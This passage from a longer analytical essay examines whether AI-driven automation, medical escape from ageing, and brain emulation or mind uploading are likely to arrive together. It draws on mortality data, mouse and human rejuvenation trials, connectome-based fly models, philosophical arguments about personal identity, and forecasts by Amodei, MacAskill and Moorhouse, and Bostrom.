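In Switzerland, the country examined in detail, 54% of the slowdown comes from children under five, whose death rates are already so low that they can hardly fall further. Only 5% comes from people over 60. Improvements among older people added 0.11 years per birth year in the earlier period and 0.09 in the forecasts. The forecasts therefore give little reason to think that progress against old-age mortality is collapsing, but they also show no sign of the acceleration that escape velocity requires.

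Bonnet and colleagues are a little more hopeful. Gains in Europe's longest-lived regions, including parts of northern Italy, Switzerland and Spain, stayed fairly steady up to 2019, and most of the slowdown occurred elsewhere. They also note that many people in the 1960s thought mortality could fall little further, shortly before better prevention and treatment of heart disease lowered it again. But even that success, one of the largest in modern medicine, reduced mortality at a small fraction of the speed de Grey needs.

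### Do past trends matter?

Critics of Olshansky mostly accept his data but object that doctors in those decades were treating heart attacks and tumours, while hardly anyone was trying to treat ageing. In *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, de Grey complains that the 2024 paper calls radical life extension "implausible" without giving any reason to think that breakthroughs against ageing are implausible. William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing, makes a similar point in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). He argues that past data show how long people can live with existing medicine but cannot show whether a new kind of medicine would change that.

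Olshansky largely agrees. He describes the limit as "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" in University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, and wants more research on slowing ageing. In 2000 he made a bet with the biologist Steven Austad, who thinks the first person to reach 150 was already alive then. Both accept that Austad can win only with a breakthrough in treating ageing, probably by mid-century.

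The critics are right that a trend in one kind of treatment can't rule out success with another, just as a thousand years of slow improvement in explosives didn't rule out nuclear weapons. But this is no evidence that the new treatments will work, and most new technologies don't bring a large jump. The trend is still a sensible forecast of what happens without such treatments, and anyone predicting escape velocity needs evidence from the treatments themselves.

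Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, notes that restricted diets, genetic changes and the drug rapamycin all extend the maximum lifespan of animals. But de Grey has argued that eating less adds roughly the same number of years in long-lived species as in short-lived ones, so a treatment that lengthens a mouse's life by a third might add only a year or so to a person's.

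### A thousand mice

In 2004 de Grey thought that researchers with about $100 million a year would probably achieve a convincing rejuvenation of middle-aged mice within ten years. He expected the announcement to cause "pandemonium" as people began to plan for much longer lives. Funding didn't reach that level, so the prediction never had a fair test, but researchers still haven't achieved that rejuvenation.

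LEV Foundation, which de Grey heads, has made the largest attempt so far to combine treatments. Its target is to add at least 12 months to both the average and the maximum lifespan of mice that normally live about 30 months, starting treatment at 18 months. LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* describes a first study of 1,000 mice, which began treatment at about 19 months, roughly equivalent to age 60 in people. The researchers tested four treatments in various combinations:

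- rapamycin, which changes how cells respond to nutrients
- a drug meant to kill worn-out cells that no longer divide
- a gene therapy to lengthen telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes
- blood-forming stem cells from young donors

The last mouse died in February 2025. Mice that received all four treatments lived longer on average than untreated mice, but their maximum lifespan didn't increase dramatically. Among males, the full combination did better than rapamycin alone for most of the study. Among females, rapamycin alone did nearly as well as all four.

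The females' results fit poorly with de Grey's theory. Rapamycin alters metabolism, while the other three treatments were meant to repair damage. Females that received only those three survived as well as the best groups for about a year, but then died quickly until their survival was no better than that of the untreated groups. LEV Foundation concludes that damage builds up again after a single treatment, and plans to repeat the doses next time. That is plausible, but the results could look the same if the treatments only postponed some deaths. One of the drugs may also have broken down in the gut before it could work.

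The next study would use 2,000 mice and eight treatments and cost about $5 million. According to Live Forever Club's *Rejuvenating aging*, key results were expected in about 2028 if the main study started in 2026 and funding continued. So far, combining treatments has helped more mice survive into old age but has not raised their maximum age.

### Making old cells young

A more recent approach, partial reprogramming, builds on work that won Shinya Yamanaka a Nobel Prize in 2012. He used four genes to return adult cells to an embryo-like state. Cells that return fully to that state lose their identity as, for example, eye or liver cells, which would be disastrous in a living person. Partial reprogramming modifies Yamanaka's method and tries to stop early, so that cells become younger but keep their function, although going too far could cause cancer.

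The US Food and Drug Administration allowed the first human trial of the treatment, ER-100, in January 2026, according to its developer, Life Biosciences (2026). In April an ophthalmologist in California injected it into the left eye of a man in his early 70s with advanced glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve (National Geographic, *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?*, 2026).

By October, three people had received the lowest dose. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reports that the treatment appeared safe and that two of the three had early signs of better vision. Three people are far too few to establish either result, and scores on vision tests can change from one visit to the next. The eye is also an unusually easy place to start, because a doctor can inject a small amount of a drug into it and very little reaches most of the body.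 Glaucoma rarely kills, so even complete success would leave the mortality hazard almost unchanged.

LEV Foundation argues that reprogramming couldn't replace other kinds of repair, because a rejuvenated cell may still sit in stiffened tissue and may contain waste that even young cells can't break down. The trial matters because a method designed to reverse ageing in cells has reached people at all, which Olshansky's data up to 2019 could not have reflected.

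### Delays AI could shorten, and delays it may not

Researchers developing such a treatment have to find a biological process worth changing, design something that changes it, test it in cells and animals, then run trials in people. AI can help most with the first two steps, which consist largely of reading, analysing data and proposing candidates. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten.

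Design is already getting faster. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job usually given to specialised biology models. Laboratory tests found evidence that proteins based on the designs attached to each of five chosen targets, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and pick candidates. About 11% of the designs attached, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*. A laboratory that made 100 of them would expect about 11 to attach, but would have to test them all to learn which. It would still not know whether any of the 11 did something useful in a cell, reached the right organ or harmed the patient.

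Better design could reduce the number of failures, and laboratories can test many candidates at once, but the length of a trial is harder to reduce. The ER-100 trial will enrol only 18 people, yet it is due to finish in March 2032, according to its trial registry entry as reproduced by Tundra Space, because doctors will follow participants for up to five years after one dose. This first trial mainly tests safety, and larger trials of whether the treatment works would normally follow. If an AI system produced ten better versions, companies could test them side by side, but they would still have to wait five years to learn each version's five-year effects on the eye.

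Survival takes longer still to measure. If a treatment completely stopped ageing in 60-year-old men, their risk of dying would stay at 0.95% a year. In a trial comparing 5,000 treated men with 5,000 untreated men, about 47 and 49 would die in the first year, too small a difference to show that the treatment worked. After five years the totals would be about 232 and 288, a difference that chance would rarely produce. A trial in 80-year-olds, who die more often, could take about three years. A treatment that immediately halved 60-year-olds' risk of dying would show its effect within a year or so.

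A trial could therefore show fairly quickly that a very powerful treatment works, but it would take much longer to show whether the effect lasts. If a trial in LEV Foundation's female mice had stopped after a year, it would have shown the repair treatments working very well without rapamycin, but the mice began to die soon afterwards.

These delays don't rule out escape velocity. If each new generation of treatments took 15 years to design and test, it could still arrive within the 20 years that de Grey allows. But those 20 years begin only when the first such treatment reaches patients, and many people now in their seventies and eighties would die before then.

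### Could a blood test replace a long trial?

If researchers could measure how fast someone was ageing, they wouldn't need to wait for deaths. Mair thinks a definitive human lifespan study is impossible, and suggests testing whether people are ageing faster or slower than expected for their age. Researchers have built many "ageing clocks" to do this, which estimate biological age from blood tests, chemical marks on DNA and other measurements. But *The Gompertz Law emerges naturally from the inter-dependencies between sub-components* points out that biological age has no precise and generally accepted definition.

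An ageing clock can predict deaths well in untreated people and still fail to show whether a treatment works. Grey hair is a fair guide to age, but dyeing it doesn't make anyone live longer. This problem is especially serious for reprogramming, which changes the chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses. Many clocks measure the same kind of marks, so a treatment might reset the clock without repairing the organ.

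Cholesterol is an example of a substitute measure that doctors have come to trust. Steele describes a recent trial in which a gene editor switched off a single gene in the liver and sharply lowered people's cholesterol. Doctors can expect this to prevent heart disease because earlier trials followed thousands of patients for years and found that lowering cholesterol led to fewer heart attacks. An ageing clock would need the same kind of evidence, so the first ageing treatments would still have to go through long trials.

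Mice could provide some of that evidence sooner. LEV Foundation has stored tissue and blood from its first study and could check whether the clocks and other markers predicted which mice would live longest. It says a useful first analysis would cost $50,000 to $100,000, which it has not been able to afford.

If a marker passed such tests in people, it could speed up development of the second and third generations of treatment, which would have to keep coming for escape velocity to last. But as treatments removed the familiar kinds of damage, people would live long enough to die of new kinds, which a marker developed on today's patients might not detect.

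## How minds could leave biology

People could also escape ageing by leaving their bodies behind, either by gradually replacing the brain or by emulating it. Brain implants are a very early step towards replacement, and models of fly brains are an early step towards emulation.

### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that matches a brain's behaviour but may not reproduce the causes inside it. An emulation must reproduce those causes. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it wasn't there.

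Max Schons, who led that project, writes in a later essay, *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), that an emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, an accurate model of how neurons fire, some other cells and chemical signals such as hormones, and connections that change with activity. No existing model has all four, even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

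### Recording a living brain

Researchers first have to record a brain while it is alive, because dead tissue doesn't show how neurons fire. They can insert electrodes, which detect each neuron's electrical pulses but reach a few thousand cells at most. Or they can genetically alter neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. This works for about a million neurons in a mouse, roughly 1% of its brain, but it is usually too slow to catch every pulse.

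Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, the share Zanichelli and colleagues require before they call a model "whole brain". The best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's neurons. The worm has to be held still, because when it crawls, its head swings too fast for the software to follow and coverage falls below a third.

Recording the activity of a whole human brain is much further off. In the 1980s, electrodes could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. Filming a million cells 20 times a second now gives 20 million. Sampling all 86 billion human neurons 200 times a second would require 17.2 trillion, which is 860,000 times as many. At the average pace since the 1980s, reaching that rate would take about another 55 years, but physical limits may stop the trend first, because light scatters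 in deep tissue and electrodes damage whatever they pass through.

Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to study small animals to learn the rules by which a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its activity. Researchers could then apply those rules to a human brain that they had mapped but whose activity they had never fully recorded. The plan fails if the rules can't be learned, or if they differ too much between flies and people.

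### Slicing, imaging and tracing

Mapping the wiring destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then lines up the images and traces every neuron through them. It sometimes traces one neuron as several or two neurons as one, so people check the results.

The cost of mapping neurons has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. To map one for a billion dollars, the cost would have to fall another 10,000-fold, to about one cent per neuron.

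Mammals' neurons are also larger and more branched. Checking a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, but a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, checking a mouse's 70 million neurons would take about 1.4 million working years. PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google, reduces this checking about 80-fold, which would still leave about 17,500 working years. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that a mouse map would take up to 17 years and that the checking alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks the map could be made in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in his essay he puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions. Both of his figures assume that software will soon do nearly all the checking.

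Expansion microscopy, a newer way of preparing tissue, could also help. It uses a polymer like the one in nappies to swell the brain to as much as 20 times its normal size, so that individual synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals, are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Coloured labels can also show which proteins are present, which matters because two synapses that look the same can have different effects. Electron microscopes produce grey images that show little of this chemistry.

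The images of one human brain would fill more than two billion terabytes before compression. The largest piece of human brain anyone has imaged at the resolution this assumes is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked 104 of them.

### From a map to a working model

The simplest model neuron in common use works like a leaky bucket. Signals from other neurons raise its voltage, which drains back towards a resting level:

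τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + I

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting level, I is the input from other neurons and τ sets how slowly V returns to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse to the neurons it connects to, and V resets.

A connectome, or wiring map, helps with only part of this. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong they are, how long a signal takes to cross them or how readily each neuron fires (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Modellers usually assume that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses, and take other values from the literature. If they have recordings of neural activity, they can adjust these values until the model's activity matches them. But many settings may fit the same recordings, so modellers also need experiments that switch particular neurons on or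 off to see what happens.

Computing hardware is a smaller obstacle than data. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a fly connectome of about 166,700 neurons on one reprogrammable chip, and is one of several such hardware projects. Schons estimates that a very simple model of a mouse brain would need about 20 GPUs, the processors that also run AI, and that one of a human brain would need about 20,000. The human model would still run slowly, because the processors would spend most of their time moving data.

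In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China used 14,000 GPUs to simulate 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The connections did not match those of a human brain, because the researchers had to guess most of the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron 600 synapses, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number.

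### What the fly models can do

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) describes the most influential fly model, which has no body and doesn't learn. Philip Shiu and his colleagues gave more than 125,000 simulated leaky integrate-and-fire neurons identical settings and connected them according to a real fly's wiring. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Experiments on living flies confirmed several predictions about feeding.

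In March 2026, the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this model to a virtual body. In the company's video, a fly walks towards food, stops to clean off dust and then eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model updates, a few of its output neurons send commands to the body, and the body's movement changes what the fly senses next.

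The brain model controlled much less of the fly's movement than the video suggests. Separate programs, already trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The brain model sent them simple commands, such as turn or speed up, and the team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affected the body. Visual input had little influence on the fly's behaviour.

The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that two weeks after Eon announced it had "uploaded" a fly, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team put a worm's connectome in control of a virtual fly body. They trained an artificial network to turn the worm connectome's outputs into leg movements, and the virtual fly walked. A lifelike walk is therefore very weak evidence that a brain model is right. Shiu conceded that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy".

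In September 2026 an international consortium published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. The map covers 166,700 neurons and includes the intact neck, so researchers can trace signals from the eyes to the legs. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the human labour at 44 years, or about half an hour per neuron.

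People were soon posting videos of the fly's brain playing computer games, including Beat Saber, in which players slash at blocks in time to music. Mineault examined the demonstrations and found that most of those with available code had no full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained so heavily on one song that it couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. In other projects, people put a flexible trained program on top of the connectome or used machine learning to change the connections. Such training can produce skills no fly has. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) kept a fly's pattern of connections, let training set the strength of each one and taught the network sums such as 38 + 45.

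A better test is to train nothing and see how much the wiring can do by itself. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, using a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. They kept Shiu's settings, placed the network of 172,433 neurons in a virtual body and let it search for 32 sources of odour among obstacles.

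| What controlled the fly | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| The measured wiring | 95% |
| The same number of connections per neuron, with partners shuffled | 18% |
| The measured wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for learning about odours | 11% |
| A random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| The fly's own leg commands, replayed with its senses off | 2% |

The shuffled network is the comparison that Eon's demonstration lacked, and the large gap shows that the real wiring matters. But of 15 pathways that researchers already understood from living flies, only seven met the team's criteria in the model. The signal for an escape jump reached the jumping muscle only after the team added by hand an electrical connection that real flies have but the map doesn't show. Some of the successes were also incomplete. Activating a steering neuron on one side sent more signals to the legs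 on that side, as the criteria required, but this turns the virtual fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

### Why a model with fixed synapses can't learn

Brains form lasting memories by changing their synapses. A model with fixed synapses can't remember an event after the activity it caused dies down. A model fly could be shocked a hundred times after smelling an odour and still approach it. An emulated person with fixed synapses might follow a sentence to its end, but couldn't remember the conversation the next day.

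Minnick and colleagues also added a learning rule to their model fly. In a real fly, dopamine weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body if it arrives while the cells that respond to an odour are active. With the same rule, the model fly began to avoid an odour it had previously approached.

At first, though, the model couldn't tell one odour from another. Any odour activated 68% of the relevant cells, compared with 5% to 10% in a living fly, so training the model on one odour changed its response to a different one just as much. The researchers had to reduce the strength of one group of synapses to 15% of its original value before the learning became reasonably specific. They knew what to aim for only because others had recorded cell activity in living flies, and nobody will have such recordings for most of a human brain.

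This was also just one rule for one kind of synapse. People's synapses change over seconds, days and years. Some disappear and new ones form, and sleep, stress, hormones and drugs all affect the process. Researchers can't image the same synapse in full detail before and after learning, because the first imaging destroys the tissue.

Small mistakes in these rules could build up. If an error strengthened a set of synapses by an extra 0.1% each day, and nothing corrected it, they would be 44% too strong after a year. Real brains have ways of stabilising themselves, but an emulation would have to copy those accurately too. An emulated person could wake up recognisably themselves and then gradually develop a different temperament, as people sometimes do on long-term medication.

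### The late 2040s, or a year after AGI

Schons expects researchers to start with small animals and scale up, with each stage depending on the one before.

| Emulation | Cost | Date | How far off the estimate could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or zebrafish larva | About $100 million | Three to eight years from now | Not given |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Ten times the cost, ten years later |
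| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

The first human emulation could therefore come as late as the 2090s, even if the small-animal projects succeed. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, also expected fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years and a human one in a few decades. This is hardly independent support, because the institute was describing the same project, which one of its scientists had co-written.

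The dates assume far more funding than the field now receives. The cost estimate for the human emulation also looks low. Schons extrapolates from current equipment prices that the first human wiring map would cost about $100 billion, so a total in the tens of billions requires those prices to fall. He is sceptical that AI will speed everything up, because the work has dozens of interdependent stages and many involve handling tissue at a speed set by chemistry.

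A much shorter estimate comes from assuming that AGI already exists and counting only the remaining physical work. Neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study learning. Researchers would then want to scan and emulate at least one mouse before a human, because scanning destroys the brain and they could not rescan it if they had missed an important molecule. Preserving, swelling and staining the human brain would take several weeks, and imaging it would take months more. The whole process might take about six months if everything worked the first time, but more than a year is more likely.

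Six months is best treated as a minimum, because it depends on several favourable assumptions. Imaging a human brain within a year would take roughly 16,000 microscopes, even if engineers could combine today's fastest designs with the best methods of swelling tissue. Imaging it in three months would take about 64,000, and manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable instruments a year. AI would also have to work out most of the learning rules by simulating molecules, with few rounds of slow laboratory experiments. Checking that an emulated mouse still behaved like a real one after six months would require watching a real mouse for six months, which would take up the whole schedule.

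The two estimates differ mainly over how much AI could speed up the development of new laboratory methods. If AGI arrived in 2035, the shorter estimate would allow a human emulation in 2036 or 2037, about a decade before Schons's date. If AI helped much less with experiments than with analysis, human emulation might not arrive until the 2040s or later, even with AGI. The shorter estimate gives no date for a future without AGI.

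No one would necessarily escape death at either date. Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Copying a particular person would require data on that person's own synapses, as well as learning rules accurate enough to keep the copy from drifting. Schons estimates that later human wiring maps would cost tens of billions of dollars each. Even at $10 billion each, mapping a million people would cost as much as the world now produces in roughly 80 years. Unless costs kept falling steeply, the median person could therefore wait a very long time to be copied after the first person was.

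### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Gradual replacement would avoid scanning a whole brain at once. In the version the philosopher David Chalmers describes in *Mind Uploading* (2014), a tiny device attaches to a neuron, learns to respond exactly as the neuron does and then takes its place. Other devices do the same until no biological neurons are left, and the person could stay awake throughout.

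Today's brain implants record the activity of neurons, which is much simpler than taking over their work. An electrode array typically records up to about 1,000 neurons at a time, or one in every 86 million in a human brain. Neuralink spreads its electrodes over 64 thin threads. Electrodes pick up signals from nearby cells, and often it isn't clear which cell produced which signal. The neurons still do the brain's work, so a patient whose implant was removed would lose a connection to a computer but no part of their mind.

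A replacement part would have to do everything its neuron did: receive signals from thousands of other cells, respond at the right moment, release or imitate the right chemicals, and change with experience. Designing one would require the same knowledge of learning rules as emulation, and the part would also have to fit inside living tissue without damaging the neurons around it.

Once engineers could replace one neuron, they would have to repeat the job 86 billion times to replace a whole brain. At one neuron a second, that would take about 2,700 years. Finishing within ten years would mean replacing about 270 neurons every second. Recording more neurons per implant would lead to better medical devices, but it wouldn't show that anyone could replace even one neuron. Schons's forecast for emulation therefore can't be used to predict when gradual replacement might become possible.

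### Survival or a copy

Suppose uploading works perfectly, and an 80-year-old woman has her brain scanned and destroyed. A computer then runs a mind with her memories and personality. Has she escaped ageing, or did she die at 80 and leave a successor? Chalmers divides this into two questions, whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be her.

Some philosophers think that only biological systems can be conscious. Others, called functionalists, think that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers supports functionalism by imagining that a person's neurons are gradually replaced with artificial parts that behave exactly as the neurons did. The person would go on talking and acting as before, and Chalmers finds it much more plausible that they would stay conscious than that their consciousness would vanish or fade. For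 it to vanish suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have to end it, which is hard to believe. If it faded slowly, the person would gradually stop experiencing sights or sounds while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed.

Someone who thinks consciousness is biological could reply that the person would be sincere but wrong. The new parts would produce the same words whether or not anyone was experiencing anything, so the words can't settle the matter. Chalmers accepts that this is logically possible, but he expects few people to believe it once they have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains.

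Even a conscious upload might not be the person who was scanned. Chalmers imagines that a man called Dave is scanned without being harmed, and a computer then runs the copy. Most people would say that the scanned man is still Dave. If so, the copy is someone new. It is hard to see how destroying the original could turn the copy into Dave, so destructive uploading seems to kill the person being uploaded.

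A second argument leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to say in which month he dies, so he apparently survives them all. He should also survive if they do it over a few hours or minutes. Instant replacement is the limit of this process, which suggests that a person would survive destructive uploading.

The two conclusions can't both be true. A pessimist can answer the second argument by saying that the intermediate stages matter. A ship remains the same ship if its owners replace one plank at a time, but an identical ship built from scratch is a different ship. An optimist can answer the first argument by saying that Dave survives as both people. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued about similar cases that this kind of survival is what we should care about, even though one person can't strictly be identical to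 two.

Chalmers leans towards optimism about uploading but would hesitate before having his own brain destroyed. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. A 2009 survey asked 931 philosophers about a related case, a teleporter that destroys a person's body and rebuilds it from new matter. Of the philosophers, 38% thought or leaned towards thinking that the person would survive, while 31% thought the person would die. The survey didn't ask about uploading, which would also change the kind of material the brain is made of.

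If the optimists are right, the 80-year-old woman has become post-mortal, although her hardware could still fail. If the pessimists are right, uploading has added a non-biological mind to the world without saving her, and she would have done better to wait for treatments that slow or repair ageing. A million such uploads would make the world more post-biological on either view, but more post-mortal only on the optimistic one. The uploads couldn't tell us which view was right, because on either view each would remember being the original person and report having survived.

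The answer also affects people who will die before uploading is possible. Chalmers points out that someone could have their brain preserved at a low temperature soon after death and uploaded much later. A person who died in 2030 might then benefit from a technology that arrived in 2090, if destructive uploading is survival and the preserved tissue still contains enough information to rebuild their mind. Nobody yet knows whether current methods preserve enough.

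## Whether the three would come together

An AI that was better than people at research could work on robots, ageing and brain scanning at the same time. Superintelligence would then be a common cause of all three transitions, and many people who expect it soon also expect the transitions to come close together. A common cause would make the dates depend on one another, but the transitions would finish close together only if each took about as long as the others once the AI existed.

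### A century of progress in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs in millions of copies and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He forecasts that it would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the five to ten years after it arrived, and calls this the "compressed 21st century".

He argues that a few broad methods, such as gene editing, drive most progress in biology, and that researchers find only about one a year. A shortage of ideas seems to hold them back more than a shortage of money. Biologists learned of the bacterial system behind CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. Millions of expert researchers could pursue hundreds of such ideas at once.

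Amodei also lists five limits on what intelligence can do. Cells and animals respond at their own speed, some questions lack data, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits slow people down, and physics rules some things out. AI might gradually work around some of these, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals. But some experiments have to be done in sequence, so he is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year. An online discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that he gives no reason why AI would stop near the level of the best humans. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks these limits would make the extra intelligence matter less than people imagine.

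Even in this optimistic forecast, the three transitions don't happen together. Amodei thinks mind uploading will probably fall outside the five-to-ten-year window. He expects people to stay employable for a while after powerful AI arrives, because they will do the parts of each job that AI can't and keep an advantage in physical work. Medicine advances furthest in the forecast, with lifespans reaching about 150 and escape velocity possibly following.

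Fitting a century of progress at the recent rate into ten years would not be enough to reach a lifespan of 150. At ages 75 to 84, death rates in Western Europe fell by 1.4% a year in the 2010s. A hundred years at that pace would cut them to about a quarter of their present level. Each halving adds about eight years to life expectancy, so the total gain would be only about 16 years. Achieving the same reduction in ten years would mean cutting mortality by about 13% a year. That is faster than escape velocity requires, but the pace would have to continue after the ten years ended. Amodei notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but he acknowledges that this came mostly from preventing early deaths. His forecast therefore depends on new treatments for ageing itself.

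MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a broader claim, that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They use a standard equation:

growth rate of technology = α · S^0.75 · A^(−2.4)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and α is a constant. The exponent on S is below 1 because researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work, and the exponent on A is negative because ideas get harder to find. Research effort has to jump about 21.5-fold to make technology improve ten times as fast, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It then has to grow by 40% a year to keep up that pace for ten years, which is about 29-fold growth over the decade. The overall increase in research effort is therefore about 620-fold.

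In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They raise the required growth from about 620-fold to 10,000-fold to allow for physical experiments and equipment, but the growth in the scenario is still a thousand times larger.

That allowance assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing laboratory work, though with diminishing returns. Suppose instead that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1/2, and that thinking is 70% of research. Unlimited thinking would then multiply research effort by only 3.3 until someone built more laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse also examine a version in which extra researchers run out of useful things to do in parallel, and concede that the case for a century's progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

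Their "century of progress" is also an average across fields. They point out that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy research could account for all of it even if medicine made no progress, and they expect drug development to speed up less than those fields. If they are right, technology as a whole would change very quickly, but brain emulation and treatments for ageing could still lag far behind.

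### Bostrom's launch, with a wait for the cure

Bostrom makes the link between superintelligence and medicine as tight as possible. In his basic model, everyone has a 2.5% annual risk of dying before launch, which gives an average of 40 more years. A failed launch kills everyone. A successful one immediately raises the average to 1,400 years. If the chance of failure is x, launching now raises life expectancy when

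(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

and this holds for any risk below about 97%.

Bostrom calls the single launch date a simplification and thinks the same trade-offs should apply to a more gradual deployment. The immediate cure is a separate assumption, and his own paper gives a reason to doubt it. He thinks AI systems just short of AGI are unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because many treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world. Superintelligence might shorten those steps but would still have to go through some of them.

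Suppose the cure comes L years after a successful launch. The average remaining life is then

40 · (1 − e^(−L/40)) + 1,400 · e^(−L/40)

The first term counts the years people live while they wait, and the second counts the long lives of those who survive the wait. The last column of the table discounts future years by 3% a year, Bostrom's middle rate.

| Delay between launch and cure | People alive at launch who live to see the cure | Average years left | Highest risk worth taking | Highest risk worth taking, with discounting |
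|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,400 | 97% | 44% |
| 10 years | 78% | 1,100 | 96% | 31% |
| 20 years | 61% | 865 | 95% | 21% |
| 40 years | 37% | 540 | 93% | 8% |

If all years count equally, a 20-year delay hardly changes the decision, because 865 years is still far more than 40. With discounting, the same delay halves the risk worth taking. In both cases, about two in five people alive at launch die before the cure arrives.

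The second column is crude, because the model gives a child and a 90-year-old the same risk. At the world's actual death rate of about 0.75% a year, about 7% of people would die during a ten-year delay, not 22%, and most of them would be old. The model also leaves out future generations, as Bostrom acknowledges. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds this focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasised the vast number of people who might live in the far future.

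### Why one cause could have three dates

Superintelligence could finish some kinds of work almost immediately, but each transition also requires its own physical steps. Automating office work takes mainly software and computers, while automating the remaining jobs takes robots. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They expect rapid improvement, but they also expect that people will have to help build the first capable robots, so the number of robots would grow fairly slowly at first. Ending death from ageing requires trials in people, and emulating a brain requires slicing and imaging it.

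The three technologies would also take different lengths of time to test. An employer can compare an AI system's accounts with an accountant's within a week. Doctors need years to learn whether a treatment for ageing keeps working. Researchers could compare an emulation's behaviour with the original person's, but no experiment would settle whether that person had survived, so some potential customers might never be convinced.

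Demand could separate the transitions further. Automation pays for itself one task at a time, so employers start buying it long before machines can do everything. Nearly everyone would want a treatment that kept them young. But demand for emulation depends on whether the other two transitions have already happened. A company with cheap AI workers would gain little from emulated ones, and a person whom medicine kept young would have less reason to let their brain be destroyed for an upload. Uploading would still allow the periodic backup copies that Bostrom mentions, which medicine can't provide and which could protect a mind from accidents as well as ageing.

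### Labour, then medicine, then emulation

Recent evidence most favours an order in which AI takes over most work, then helps to end ageing, and brain emulation comes last. For this to happen, machine learning must reach human level without copying brains, and robots must become capable and cheap before ageing treatments finish their trials.

The first requirement looks much closer than emulation. General-purpose models already help with office work and protein design. Partial reprogramming is only in its first small human trial, and nobody has fully emulated even a worm. The second requirement is less certain, because robots still perform poorly at varied physical work. This order is therefore easier to defend for the median occupation than for the last occupation to be automated.

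### Emulation first

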